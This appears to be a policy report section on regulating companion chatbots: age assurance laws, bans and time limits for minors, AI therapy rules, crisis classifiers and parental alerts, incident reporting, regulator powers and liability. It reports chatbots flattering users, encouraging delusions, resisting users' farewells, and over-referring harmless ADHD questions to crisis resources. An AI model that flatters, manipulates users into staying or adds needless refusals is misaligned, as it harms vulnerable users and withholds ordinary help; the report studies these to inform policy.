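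## Should access be limited by age, time or purpose?

Bans on chatbot behaviour work only if operators can change what their chatbots write. Limiting access reduces the number of conversations, so it can prevent harm even if the chatbot behaves no better, but it also removes helpful conversations. Lawmakers have therefore tried to single out the riskiest conversations by the user's age, the time spent or the purpose.

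### How operators establish a user's age

Eichen and Leong point out that many state chatbot laws protect minors only when the operator knows or should know their age. Such a law gives operators a reason not to ask users how old they are. The laws in California, New York and Colorado go further.

| | Adam's Law (California) | New York's 2026 law | Colorado's 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic duty | Determine each user's age | Establish that a user is an adult before providing any listed feature | Estimate each user's age |
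| Way to avoid checking | Treat every user as a child | Remove the listed features for everyone | None in the official summary |
| Whether a stated age is enough | Usually in apps, through the device's age signal; not on the web, under proposed rules | Only if the user claims to be a minor | Depends on whether the method is commercially reasonable or generally accepted |

For apps, California relies on an age signal from the device's operating system. During setup, the system asks an adult for the birth date or age of the device's main user. It converts the answer into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. When someone downloads and opens a chatbot app, the app requests the bracket but receives no name or birth date. Under the Digital Age Assurance Act, as amended in 2026 and reproduced by CalMatters (2026), the developer must treat this signal as the main evidence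 of the user's age unless it has "clear and convincing" information that the signal is wrong.

Nobody has to verify the age the adult enters. The signal also describes the device's main user, so a 12-year-old who borrows her father's laptop counts as an adult. A chatbot operator could notice some of these mistakes, since children mention their teachers and homework. It is unclear whether a remark about a maths teacher would count as clear and convincing information. The act's examples involve ages an account holder has given the developer.

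A web browser may provide no age signal, in which case operators must meet the standard in California's 2024 social media law, for which the attorney general has proposed detailed rules. According to Eichen and Leong, the proposal accepts facial age estimation, government identification and cryptographic proofs that someone is an adult, but not a user's own statement of their age. The California Department of Justice's *Initial Statement of Reasons* adds that a method must give consistent results and have a measurable accuracy rate. A boy whose phone lists him as an adult might therefore pass the age check in a chatbot's app but fail it on the chatbot's website.

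An operator in California can avoid all this by giving everyone the protections meant for children. It would then turn off the chatbot's memory and notifications for adults too and limit their time, and it could lift those limits only for someone it actually knew was not a child. This might suit a homework helper, but few adults would choose a general assistant that worked this way.

New York gives operators less discretion. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) requires at least two methods of checking age until the attorney general's rules are in place. One must either work without government identification or let the user stay anonymous to the operator. Operators must delete the information immediately after the check, unless another law requires them to keep it. Because the listed features include personal opinions and the use of older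 personal information, most operators will probably want to check adults' ages to keep offering these features to adults. The Business Council objected that an earlier version of the bill "effectively gates all users".

Colorado's law covers publicly available AI systems that primarily simulate human conversation, and takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), operators must estimate every user's age, but most duties towards minors begin only when the operator knows that a user is a minor. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) would clarify when an operator has wilfully ignored clear evidence of a user's age. Without such a rule, an operator could estimate a user's age and ignore the result.

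### Errors, privacy and exclusion

Facial age estimation is the easiest of these methods to measure. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published tests of six programs in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation: Age Estimation and Verification*. On visa photographs, the average error was 3.1 years, down from 4.3 in NIST's 2014 tests. Errors were usually larger for women's faces. Newer programs may be more accurate.

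An average error of 3.1 years in estimating age matters a great deal near 18. If errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, their standard deviation is about 3.9 years. An operator could accept anyone who looks at least 18, or raise the cut-off to 25 as a safety margin.

| True age | Share accepted with a cut-off of 18 | Share accepted with a cut-off of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 22% | 0.5% |
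| 17 | 40% | 2% |
| 20 | 70% | 10% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 90% |

The higher cut-off stops nearly all 17-year-olds, but it also turns away 90% of 20-year-olds, who would need another check. They would often have to show an identity document, so young adults bear most of the burden of keeping children out.

Checking identity documents is more accurate but exposes more information. *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety*, a guide by the law firm Kelley Drye, cites the 2025 breach at the messaging service Discord as an example of the security risks of having individual sites check ages. The breach may have exposed images of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Deleting documents promptly, as New York requires, reduces this danger. Cryptographic proofs could reduce it further, because a trusted issuer confirms that someone is over 18 without the chatbot's operator seeing the document.

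The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objects even to California's signal. Its Deeplinks post *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2026) argued that a draft of the 2026 amendments endangered internet users' speech, privacy and security. The draft would have required all browsers and websites to request users' ages. The signed version drops that requirement and exempts open-source operating systems, which addresses some of the EFF's objections but not its objection to age signals themselves.

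Age checks also exclude some adults. Some have no current identity document, and others don't want to link their identity to a conversation about addiction or an abusive partner. Deleting the document straight away may not reassure them. Even if an age check is constitutional, it can keep away someone who needs help.

### Barring minors from companion chatbots

The strictest age limit is a ban. In 2025, Common Sense Media concluded that nobody under 18 should use AI companions. That October, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, a federal bill that would require age verification and bar companies from providing AI companions to minors. But Governor Newsom vetoed California's AB 1064 the same month, arguing that the state could not prepare young people for a world full of AI by keeping them from using it.

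Character.AI then imposed its own ban, announcing in late October 2025 that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by November 25. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day, and this limit was due to shrink. It offered them other features, such as making stories and videos. It also introduced its own age-estimation model, with outside verification as a further check. The decision shows that a companion app can exclude minors from its main product, but it doesn't show how many left, lied about their age or moved to another app.

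The best argument for banning companion apps for children is that nobody has to decide which compliments are excessive or how rare failures must be. Children would also lose less from this ban than from a ban on AI tutors. But California defines companion chatbots so broadly that a ban using its definition could cover ChatGPT. A ban limited to apps sold as companions would avoid this, but it would not protect children who confide in a general assistant.

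A ban may also put the children who evade it at greater risk. Suppose 100 children would use a version with protections for minors if it were available. A ban stops 70 of them, but the other 30 pass as adults and get the unprotected version. If that version is more than about 3.3 times as dangerous for a child as the protected one, the ban causes more harm in total. Nobody has measured these numbers, and they will differ between products. A ban makes the most sense when an app's maker cannot offer a much safer children's version and age checks work well.

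### How California's time limits work

Adam's Law limits children's time with chatbots from July 1, 2027. The default limits are one hour per continuous session and two hours per day, according to the signed text reproduced by CalMatters. Only a parent can change these limits, and a child whose account has no linked parent stays under them. Parents must also be able to block access altogether for children under 16.

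The daily limit covers all of an operator's chatbots combined but doesn't count time spent on other operators' chatbots, so a boy could spend two hours on ChatGPT, two on Gemini and two on Replika without any of the three companies breaking the law. The limit also applies whatever the child is using the chatbot for. If a general assistant counts as a companion chatbot, a girl who spends two hours on a history essay has no time left to ask it about a panic attack. The law requires operators to refer suicidal children to a crisis service, but it has no express exception to the time limit for a child in distress. Operators could at least show a crisis number when the time runs out.

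The hourly limit might help with safeguards that weaken in long conversations, as OpenAI has said ChatGPT's can. But that weakening probably depends on how much text the model has received, rather than how long the child has been chatting. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026), the June draft limited time on a "single conversation". The signed law limits a "single continuous usage session" and does not specify how long a break must be before another session can begin. A 17-year-old may be able to take a short break, reopen the same conversation and give the model all the earlier text again. The default ban on using old conversations in new ones probably makes this harder for younger children.

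Time limits also depend on parents noticing a problem and on children accepting the rule. An analysis by the California Legislature describes a Texas lawsuit about an autistic 17-year-old who became isolated after growing attached to a chatbot, and whose parents tried to limit his use. Adam's Law requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging children to evade parental controls or hide their use. A limit built into the app may be easier to keep than one a parent must enforce every evening.

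### What happened when China limited gaming

The closest real-world test of such limits comes from video games. In 2019 China limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days and three hours on public holidays. In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) examined more than seven billion hours of play from before and after the rule and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming fell. Accounts were slightly more likely to show heavy play afterwards.

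The data did not show players' ages, which weakens this as evidence against time limits. If minors accounted for 6% of heavy play and the rule halved that amount, the total would fall by only 3%, which other changes in the market could hide. The study also covered only games built with one company's software. It shows that the rule did not greatly reduce heavy play overall in those games, but not whether the rule failed among children.

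In 2021, China tightened its limit on minors' gaming to one hour a day on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Tencent, the country's largest games company, reported that minors' share of playing time on its Chinese games fell from 6.4% in September 2020 to 0.7% in September 2021, but children who borrowed an adult's account would count as adults. In 2022, a report from a Chinese games industry body said that more than three quarters of minors played for less than three hours a week. The industry had an interest in showing it had solved the problem, so both figures probably overstate the rule's success. Even so, a strict and well-enforced limit probably reduced play among at least some children.

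California's limits on chatbots are easier to evade than China's limits on games. China applied its rule across companies and tied accounts to real identities, while Adam's Law lets a child start again with another operator and often relies on an unverified age. But switching chatbots may be harder than switching games, because a child attached to a particular companion cannot move their shared history to a rival app. The daily limit may therefore restrict attached users more than casual ones.

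However, less time with a chatbot does not necessarily mean less harm. Heavier users in the MIT and OpenAI trial had worse outcomes, but the trial could not show whether longer use caused them. In De Freitas and colleagues' study of farewells, the most effective hint worked as well after five minutes as after fifteen. A time limit protects children mainly from harms that build up over many hours, and much less from a single piece of bad advice.

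### Limits on AI therapy

Some states limit what a chatbot may be used for, and therapy is the main example. An Illinois law signed in August 2025 bars anyone from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for notes and scheduling, but may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. The law exempts peer support, religious counselling and self-help material that does not claim to offer therapy.

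Colorado's narrower rule bars operators from presenting a chatbot's output as coming from, endorsed by or equivalent to the services of certain licensed professionals. The Colorado Department of Law has proposed judging violations by what a reasonable user would believe, which would distinguish a chatbot that poses as a psychologist from one that plays a psychologist in a story.

Such laws protect people from products that falsely claim to offer therapy, but do little for people who seek help from a product that never made that claim. About a tenth of American adults use chatbots for emotional support. Healthier Colorado (2026), an advocacy group, cites a national study that found millions of young Americans had asked generative AI for mental health advice. More than 40% had never been directed to professional help or crisis resources.

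Users may not know their purpose when they begin. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 of the top-ranked posts in a Reddit community for people with AI partners. Many of the relationships had begun unintentionally, while the person was using the chatbot for something practical. The researchers used a language model to classify the posts, and a second model agreed with it only moderately. Good stories may also be overrepresented among popular posts. Still, these accounts show how someone who starts using a chatbot to edit letters can come to confide in it without ever choosing a companion app.

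An operator could try to enforce a purpose limit by making its assistant refuse all emotional conversations. A filter would then have to distinguish users who are sad from users who want help with a sad short story. Even if the filter worked perfectly, distressed users would get only a referral. That may be the safest reply in an emergency, but it is a poor one for someone who wants to talk about a bad day at work.

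A complete ban on AI therapy could also keep out products that work. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin et al., 2025) tested Therabot, a purpose-built chatbot, in a trial of 210 adults. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 51% over four weeks, more than in the waiting-list group. Staff monitored the conversations, so the result may not hold for an unsupervised app, let alone ChatGPT. But Illinois appears to bar companies from offering even a successful chatbot like this to the public as therapy unless a licensed professional conducts the treatment. Approving such products on the evidence of trials would be better than banning them all.

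### When users lose a chatbot

Any limit on access can hurt people who already depend on the chatbot. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play, and many users complained that their companions had become cold. Replika restored the feature for existing users the next month. In *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) found that users often felt the companion they knew had gone after the removal, and that those who felt this way were more likely to mourn it. In further experiments, users reported feeling closer to their AI companion than to their best human friend.

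OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o brought a similar reaction. Lai (2026), in *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"*, analysed 1,482 social media posts about the first withdrawal, in August 2025. Some people had built their work around the model, and others had a personal bond with it. The lack of choice helped turn individual complaints into a protest about users' rights. OpenAI restored the model, then retired it in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. Grief over updates was also one of the six main themes that Pataranutaporn and colleagues found in the Reddit community they studied.

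These studies show that the grief is real, but not how common it is or how long it lasts, because people who were little affected had little reason to post. Zhao and colleagues paid people to give up AI and found that their loneliness fell slightly. That is weak evidence about someone who loses a companion for good, since most of the participants used ChatGPT for work and knew they could have it back.

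Keeping new users from becoming attached to a chatbot will cause less grief than cutting off users who already are. Lawmakers could apply strict limits to new accounts first, then phase them in for everyone else. Operators could give notice, let users save their conversations and reduce access gradually, as Character.AI planned to do. New York's law sets a single date, January 1, 2027, when a teenager's chatbot may stop discussing what he told it the day before, so operators would do well to explain the change to him beforehand. Delaying limits, however, lets more users become attached to a risky product.

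### Should adults face limits too?

Most of these laws do not restrict adults once an operator has established their age. Adults generally have the right to make their own decisions, including bad ones, and legislators are poorly placed to judge which attachments are good for them. A widower who talks to a chatbot for three hours every evening may be avoiding his friends or may have none left. A two-hour limit would treat both cases alike. Enforcing it across operators would also require tracking how long each adult talks to every chatbot.

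But people over 18 can be manipulated too. Nearly all the trial evidence on flattery comes from adults, and the woman who came to believe she could reach her dead brother was 26. The free-choice argument is also weaker when the product works against the user's own decision. In the farewell study, many of the people who kept writing were repeating that they wanted to leave, so helping them leave would have respected their choice.

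The law could therefore let adults set their own limits. They could choose a daily allowance, turn off late-night access or lock an account for a month, and the operator would have to honour that choice until the period ended. Gamblers in many places can already exclude themselves from betting sites. The chatbot should not be able to talk the user out of the limit, and crisis information should remain available. Some people who need a limit will never set one, and others will open a second account. Even so, the evidence is too weak to justify compulsory limits on adults, since the average effects of chatbots on loneliness are small and can be either helpful or harmful. Voluntary limits would help at least some people who want to stop but find it hard.

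## What oversight should continue after release?

Tests, bans and limits on access can't prevent every conversation from going wrong. When one does, the damage depends on how soon someone notices and acts. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days because ordinary users could see the fault. A fault that appears in one conversation in 100,000 could last for months unless someone is assigned to look for it.

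A user who is planning suicide needs help within minutes, whatever caused the crisis. Someone also has to look for patterns across many separate conversations, so that a faulty chatbot can be corrected within days. California's new laws cover helping users in crisis in much more detail than correcting faulty chatbots.

### What California requires in a crisis

SB 243 bars operators from offering a companion chatbot to users of any age without a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the signed text, requires the protocol to include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline.

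Adam's Law adds a duty towards children from July 1, 2027. If an operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a quick way to reach the 988 crisis line or an equivalent, or do both. An operator that chooses to notify a parent must do so as soon as practicable, unless that would risk serious harm to the child. An operator can therefore comply without telling a parent. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the June 2026 draft would have required operators to alert linked parents within 12 hours whenever an account showed a substantial risk of any harm the bill covered.

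If the operator learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years. It must also keep these records after alerting a parent to an imminent threat. If it only connected the child to the 988 crisis line, it arguably has no duty to keep them, which looks like a drafting mistake.

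The law requires an operator to respond to a threat only after it "determines" that one exists, and sets no standard for how well the operator must look for threats. An operator with a poor detector will therefore have to respond to fewer of them.

### Why most alarms can be false

Operators usually use a classifier to look for users in crisis. This program scores messages for signs of danger and flags those above a threshold. Its sensitivity is the share of at-risk users it flags, and its specificity is the share of other users it does not flag.

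Suppose that 0.15% of users are at risk, which is OpenAI's estimate of the share who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Among a million users, 1,500 are at risk and 998,500 are not. A classifier with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 1,485 of the first group and 9,985 of the second. The share of flagged users who are truly at risk is

1,485 / (1,485 + 9,985) ≈ 13%

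So about 87% of the alarms are false, even though the classifier classifies 99% of the people in each group correctly. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Raising the threshold cuts false alarms but misses more people in danger. These invented classifiers show the trade-off for a million users:

| Sensitivity and specificity | At-risk users flagged | At-risk users missed | Other users flagged | Share of flagged users at risk |
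|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% and 99% | 1,485 | 15 | 9,985 | 13% |
| 90% and 99.9% | 1,350 | 150 | 999 | 57% |
| 50% and 99.99% | 750 | 750 | 100 | 88% |

Human review would raise the share of correct alerts from 13% to 57% if reviewers confirmed 90% of the real cases that the first classifier flags and wrongly confirmed 10% of the false ones. But reviewers see only the text. With 1.2 billion weekly users, they would also have to check nearly 14 million flags a week, which would take about 17,000 full-time reviewers at three minutes per flag.

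### Who should receive an alert?

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after one. Showing a hotline number to someone who doesn't need it does little harm, so operators can set a low threshold for showing it. But a user who sees the number after every sad remark may stop noticing it.

A false alert to a parent does more harm. It may reveal something the child said in confidence, or get the child punished for writing a dark short story. At 13% accuracy there are almost seven false alerts for each correct one, so alerts are worthwhile only if a correct one does about seven times as much good as a false one does harm. That may well be true of alerts about suicide, but probably not of alerts about a vague risk to a child's wellbeing. This makes the signed law's narrower trigger easier to defend than the draft's. Even a correct alert can do harm if the parent is contributing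 to the child's distress or danger, and an operator will often have only the child's word for that.

Police referrals are even harder to justify, because people who plan attacks are much rarer than people who consider suicide. If one user in a million were preparing an attack, the 99% classifier would flag about 10,000 harmless users for every dangerous one. A police visit can frighten a teenager or escalate a crisis, so no operator should refer people to the police based on a classifier's flag alone.

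A shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which eight people died, showed the harm that can follow when a company is cautious about reporting a user to the police. OpenAI wrote to a Canadian minister that its automated system had detected the perpetrator's ChatGPT account and that staff had then reviewed it. The company banned the account in June 2025, before the shooting, but did not tell the police because it saw no credible and imminent planning. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post by a law firm critical of the company, says that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police.

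The classifier flagged this account, and people made the decision that critics now dispute. OpenAI has since changed its policy and says it would have sent the messages to the police under the new one, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). But any threshold low enough to cover this account would also cover others whose owners never hurt anyone. Nobody outside the company can say how many, so outsiders can't judge whether the new threshold is better.

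Michael Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, opposes lowering the threshold for reports to the police. He argues that companies should instead publish their standards for escalating cases, along with yearly totals of disclosures to governments and police. This would at least let the public debate the threshold using these numbers. Adam's Law contains no duty to call the police, and its crisis rules cover threats to the child but not to other people.

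### The privacy cost of scanning

A classifier that looks for users in crisis must also scan the conversations of users who are not. If 1% of the users not in crisis were wrongly flagged every week, independently and at random, about 41% of them would be flagged at least once in a year. In reality, the errors would fall repeatedly on some of the same people, such as crime novelists and nurses. A stranger might read what any wrongly flagged user wrote.

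People who know this may stop confiding, including some who would have accepted a hotline number. An operator can limit the intrusion by having software do the first check, showing reviewers only the passages they need and deleting false alarms quickly. It can also ask users for permission first. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults name someone the company may alert. When its software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to do so in under an hour, and any alert they send contains no chat details or transcripts. Giving adults this choice seems a fair balance, although it doesn't help people who have nobody to name.

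### Do the alerts work?

OpenAI has offered parental alerts since September 2025. In Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, the company's head of youth and families says that full-time employees review every flagged case before OpenAI alerts a parent, and that it aims to send the alert within an hour of the message. In an earlier test, in November 2025, Common Sense Media waited from 24 to more than 48 hours for alerts, and some never came.

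Common Sense Media tested the alerts again after OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. For *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), its testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account and posed as teenagers in crisis. No parent account received an alert, although the conversations contained explicit statements about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating and lasted from under five minutes to an hour.

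OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. It told the Associated Press that most of the testing may have finished before the three hours had passed, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). Common Sense Media says some of the accounts had been linked for longer, but it doesn't say how many. OpenAI's objection weakens the result but doesn't fully explain it. A tester could settle the matter by linking accounts, waiting a day and then repeating the conversations.

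Two older accounts did produce alerts. On one, before the launch, testers sent 541 messages that psychiatrists had judged serious enough for a crisis referral. They received two alerts, one three hours after the first such message and the other three days after it. After the launch, 251 such messages on the other account produced two alerts, both within an hour of testing on the topic. A sensible system would not alert a parent after every message, so the total of four alerts for 792 messages is less worrying than the delays and the absence of any further alert while the conversations continued. Parents also couldn't tell from the alerts when the conversation had taken place.

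Common Sense Media concluded that ChatGPT's alerts depend on a history of troubling conversations. This is still a guess, because it is based on only four alerts. If it is right, a child who has used ChatGPT only for homework would get little protection the first time she mentions suicide.

Referrals inside the chat were more frequent but uneven. The testers gave ChatGPT the same 201 prompts before and after the launch. Psychiatrists thought every prompt warranted a crisis resource.

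| Share of replies that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Named a hotline, professional or general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Named a hotline, for suicide and self-harm prompts only | 88% | 77% |

ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which needed one. The clinicians judged much of the advice sound, and telling a trusted adult may help more than being given a phone number. OpenAI may also have changed the model between the two rounds, so the new teen settings did not necessarily cause the drop.

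Common Sense Media rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18, despite having partnered with OpenAI on the abandoned ballot measure and, as ABC News notes, receiving funding from the company.

### What operators have to publish

From July 1, 2027, SB 243 requires operators to report every year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. Each report gives the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and describes the operator's protocols on suicidal thoughts. The office posts data from the reports online.

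A count of referrals alone is hard to interpret. It could rise because the operator gained users, more of them were in distress, detection improved, or the chatbot began showing hotline numbers to people who asked about ADHD. According to a July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of the bill would have required regular independent audits and data on how often suicidal thoughts came up, whether the user or the chatbot raised them. The signed law requires neither.

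OpenAI voluntarily publishes more than this, including estimates of distress among its users, test scores and the results of clinicians' reviews. But parents would need other figures to judge the alerts. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* asks for some of them, including the number of linked accounts and how many alerts are late or missed. Josh Golin of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, told Engadget he wanted to know how many chats OpenAI flags each day, how many people review them and how long they spend on each.

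Missed cases are the hardest to count. The first classifier in the table misses 15 people among the 988,530 users it does not flag, so a reviewer would have to check about 66,000 unflagged users, on average, to find one. Test accounts would take far less work. A regulator could use them to send each chatbot several hundred invented crises every month and publish how many led to a referral or an alert, and how quickly.

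### What drug and aircraft reporting have that chatbots lack

Other industries also sell products whose rare failures appear only in use. They rely on reports of those failures, which works only if someone has a duty to report, the reports can be turned into failure rates, and someone investigates them.

| | Drugs in the United States | Aircraft in the United States | Companion chatbots in California |
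|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | Makers report serious side effects missing from the label within 15 days | Operators report accidents and certain serious incidents immediately | No duty to report individual incidents to the state |
| Denominator | Prescriptions and health records | Flights and hours flown | Operators hold the figures but need not publish them |
| Investigator | FDA | National Transportation Safety Board | No specialised body |

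Under Adam's Law, operators must let outsiders report child safety incidents to them from July 2027, and the Attorney General must open a channel for consumer complaints by January 1, 2028. But operators don't have to pass on the reports they receive. The signed law also omits a provision in the June draft that would have let people who used an operator's reporting channel read other people's reports. Reading them might have helped parents notice that their child's case was not unusual.

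Raw counts of reports mislead because they ignore how many people use each app. Thirty reports of delusions about an app with 100 million users will get more press coverage than three reports about an app with one million users. But the larger app has 0.3 reports per million users, while the smaller one has 3 per million, ten times the rate.

Even a rate has to be compared with what would be expected without the chatbot. About nine people in 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, roughly 2,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would die by suicide every week even if it had no effect on anyone. Some of them will have discussed their plans with it. Drug regulators face the same difficulty, and they treat a cluster of reports as a reason to investigate, not as proof that the drug caused the harm.

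Aviation also encourages pilots and controllers to report their own mistakes, through a confidential programme run by NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. The Safety Board, which investigates accidents, is separate from that regulator, and US law keeps its conclusions out of damages suits. An engineer who notices that a chatbot is encouraging delusions has no comparable programme to report it to. A legislature could create one, but it should protect the person who reports the fault without excusing the company from fixing it.

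Drug and aviation oversight both fall short of their reputations. Doctors and patients leave many side effects unreported. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, American regulators let the model keep flying until a second one crashed the following March.

Chatbots are easier to oversee in one respect, because the operator often has a complete record of what the product said, whereas a doctor must rely on a patient's memory of which pills he took. But harm from a chatbot is easier to overlook than a crash, because it may happen weeks after the conversations, to someone whose family never knew about them. A useful reporting rule would therefore start with events that somebody can recognise, such as a death, a hospital stay or a credible complaint that a chatbot encouraged self-harm. Operators would have a fixed number of days to report these to the state, along with the chatbot's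 version and the number of conversations it had held.

### Access for researchers

Outside researchers can look for patterns that an operator has missed or would prefer not to find. As signed, Adam's Law gives them no audit data, but the audits mostly examine paperwork. Researchers would learn more by linking conversations to later surveys of users' health, with the users' consent. Users can donate their own transcripts, as some did for Chu and colleagues, but volunteers may differ from other users. An operator could instead invite a random sample of users to take part and let approved researchers study the records on its own secure computers. Those records would still be very private, because details such as an account of someone's marriage could identify them even with names removed.

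Outside testing raises fewer privacy problems because the testers pose as invented users. Such testing would be easier if the law protected good-faith testers from bans or lawsuits when a company's terms forbid invented identities.

Nobody has shown that alerts do any good, but researchers could also test this. Golin suggested trying them with a smaller group first and checking whether teenagers fare better overall. An operator could give a new type of alert to a random half of consenting families and compare the two groups some months later. Everyone would still get the usual crisis referrals.

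### Power to order a change or withdrawal

Reports are of little use unless someone can act on them. Under Adam's Law, the Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. A child who has suffered actual harm from certain violations, or a parent on the child's behalf, can also seek one. SB 243 gives the same right to anyone injured by a violation of its rules. Such orders can require major changes, as when a New Mexico court ordered Meta in August 2026 to overhaul its safeguards for teenagers, including those on its AI chatbots, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

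Neither California law lets an official order a withdrawal without going to court. This protects companies from hasty or political decisions, but going to court can be slow. The hypothetical update that put two people a day in hospital would hospitalize 120 if a court took 60 days to stop it, compared with six if a regulator could suspend it after three days.

A reasonable compromise would let a regulator suspend an update for two weeks on evidence of serious harm, but require a court's approval to extend the suspension. The regulator would usually order the operator to restore the previous version, so that users still have a chatbot. Operators would have to keep that version ready to run. The regulator should also check whether the old version handles suicidal users worse, because if it does, restoring it could do more harm than the fault in the update.

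Restoring an old version works only where someone controls the copies. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot recall them, and hundreds of small apps may be running the faulty model. The regulator would have to find each operator and order it to switch, so operators should have to tell the regulator which model they use.

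## Who should be liable when a chatbot does harm?

A regulator's order may stop a fault from hurting more people, but it doesn't compensate those already hurt. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, can compensate them. It also gives companies a reason to look for dangers that no statute lists. Courts still have to decide how much of the risk is the operator's responsibility when the operator knows that some conversations will go wrong but not which ones.

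### Four claims about one conversation

Suppose a sleepless man tells a chatbot that he is invincible and can drive around the clock, as in OpenAI's example. The chatbot cheerfully asks him how it feels, and he drives off, falls asleep and injures himself and a cyclist. American law offers at least four ways to hold the operator responsible, though the details vary by state.

| Claim | What the claimant has to show | In this case |
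|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company did not take reasonable care, and this caused the injury | It never tested how the chatbot responds to signs of mania |
| Design defect | The product's design was unreasonably dangerous, even if the company was careful | It trained the chatbot to encourage people and added no check for such signs |
| Failure to warn | The company knew or could have known of a danger and did not tell users | It knew that its safeguards weakened in long conversations and kept quiet |
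| Deceptive practice | The company's statements were likely to mislead consumers | It advertised the chatbot as safe for anyone at any hour |

In California, a claimant can prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The claimant can instead show that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The second option helps claimants a great deal because the company has the test results.

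The warning claim is weaker here because a man who thinks he is invincible would probably have ignored a warning, and the cyclist would never have seen it. A state could bring the deception claim even if nobody had crashed, but only if the company had misled people about the chatbot's safety.

### When is it unreasonable to leave out a safeguard?

Negligence law does not require the operator to have foreseen this particular man, only this kind of harm. To decide whether the operator should have done more, courts often weigh costs against benefits. Judge Learned Hand put the test into a formula in 1947. Leaving out a safeguard is unreasonable if

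B < P × L

B is the burden of the safeguard, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of the loss.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has 100 million conversations a year and responds badly to a user in danger in 5 of every 100,000, or 5,000 in total. If one in 500 of these failures leads to a serious injury, ten people are injured each year, at an average loss of $1.5 million. A program that recognises signs of mania and recommends rest would cost $2 million a year, including the annoyance of false alarms, and prevent four of the injuries. Leaving it out is unreasonable because those four injuries would cause $6 million in losses.

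A stricter program would end every conversation that mentions lack of sleep. It would prevent one more injury but cost another $8 million, mostly because it would cut off students and parents of newborns. The operator can reasonably choose not to adopt it.

In practice, nobody knows the failure rate this precisely. The $2 million program is worth its cost only if the chatbot fails at least 1.7 times in 100,000. By the rule of three, the operator would need about 180,000 tests without a failure to show a lower rate. If it ran only 10,000 and saw no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 30 in 100,000. The operator then cannot show that the program was unnecessary, but the injured cyclist may be unable to show that it was worth its cost. The outcome may depend on who has the burden of proof. In a negligence case that is usually the claimant, but in a Californian design case it can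 be the company.

### Who should pay for the failures that remain?

Even with the $2 million program, six people a year are injured, at a cost of $9 million. Under negligence law they bear that loss themselves, because the operator took reasonable care. Strict liability makes the operator pay regardless.

Both sides of this dispute can appeal to the limits of testing. *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, the company replied that no system is perfect. That is true, and a company is not careless merely because it failed to do the impossible. But a claimant can argue that a company accepts a risk on other people's behalf when it releases a chatbot it knows will sometimes fail. The company could at least warn those people, limit the riskiest uses or pay for the injuries as a business expense.

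The law already holds manufacturers liable for some unavoidable failures. If one bottle in a million leaves the factory with a hidden flaw and explodes, its maker is generally liable even if no inspection could have found the flaw. A rare bad reply from a chatbot is similar because it departs from what the company intended. But people are more likely to disagree about whether a reply was bad than about whether a bottle exploded.

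Under strict liability, the operator in the example would still pay $1.5 million for an injury rather than spend $8 million on the stricter program to prevent it, but it would have a reason to invent cheaper safeguards.

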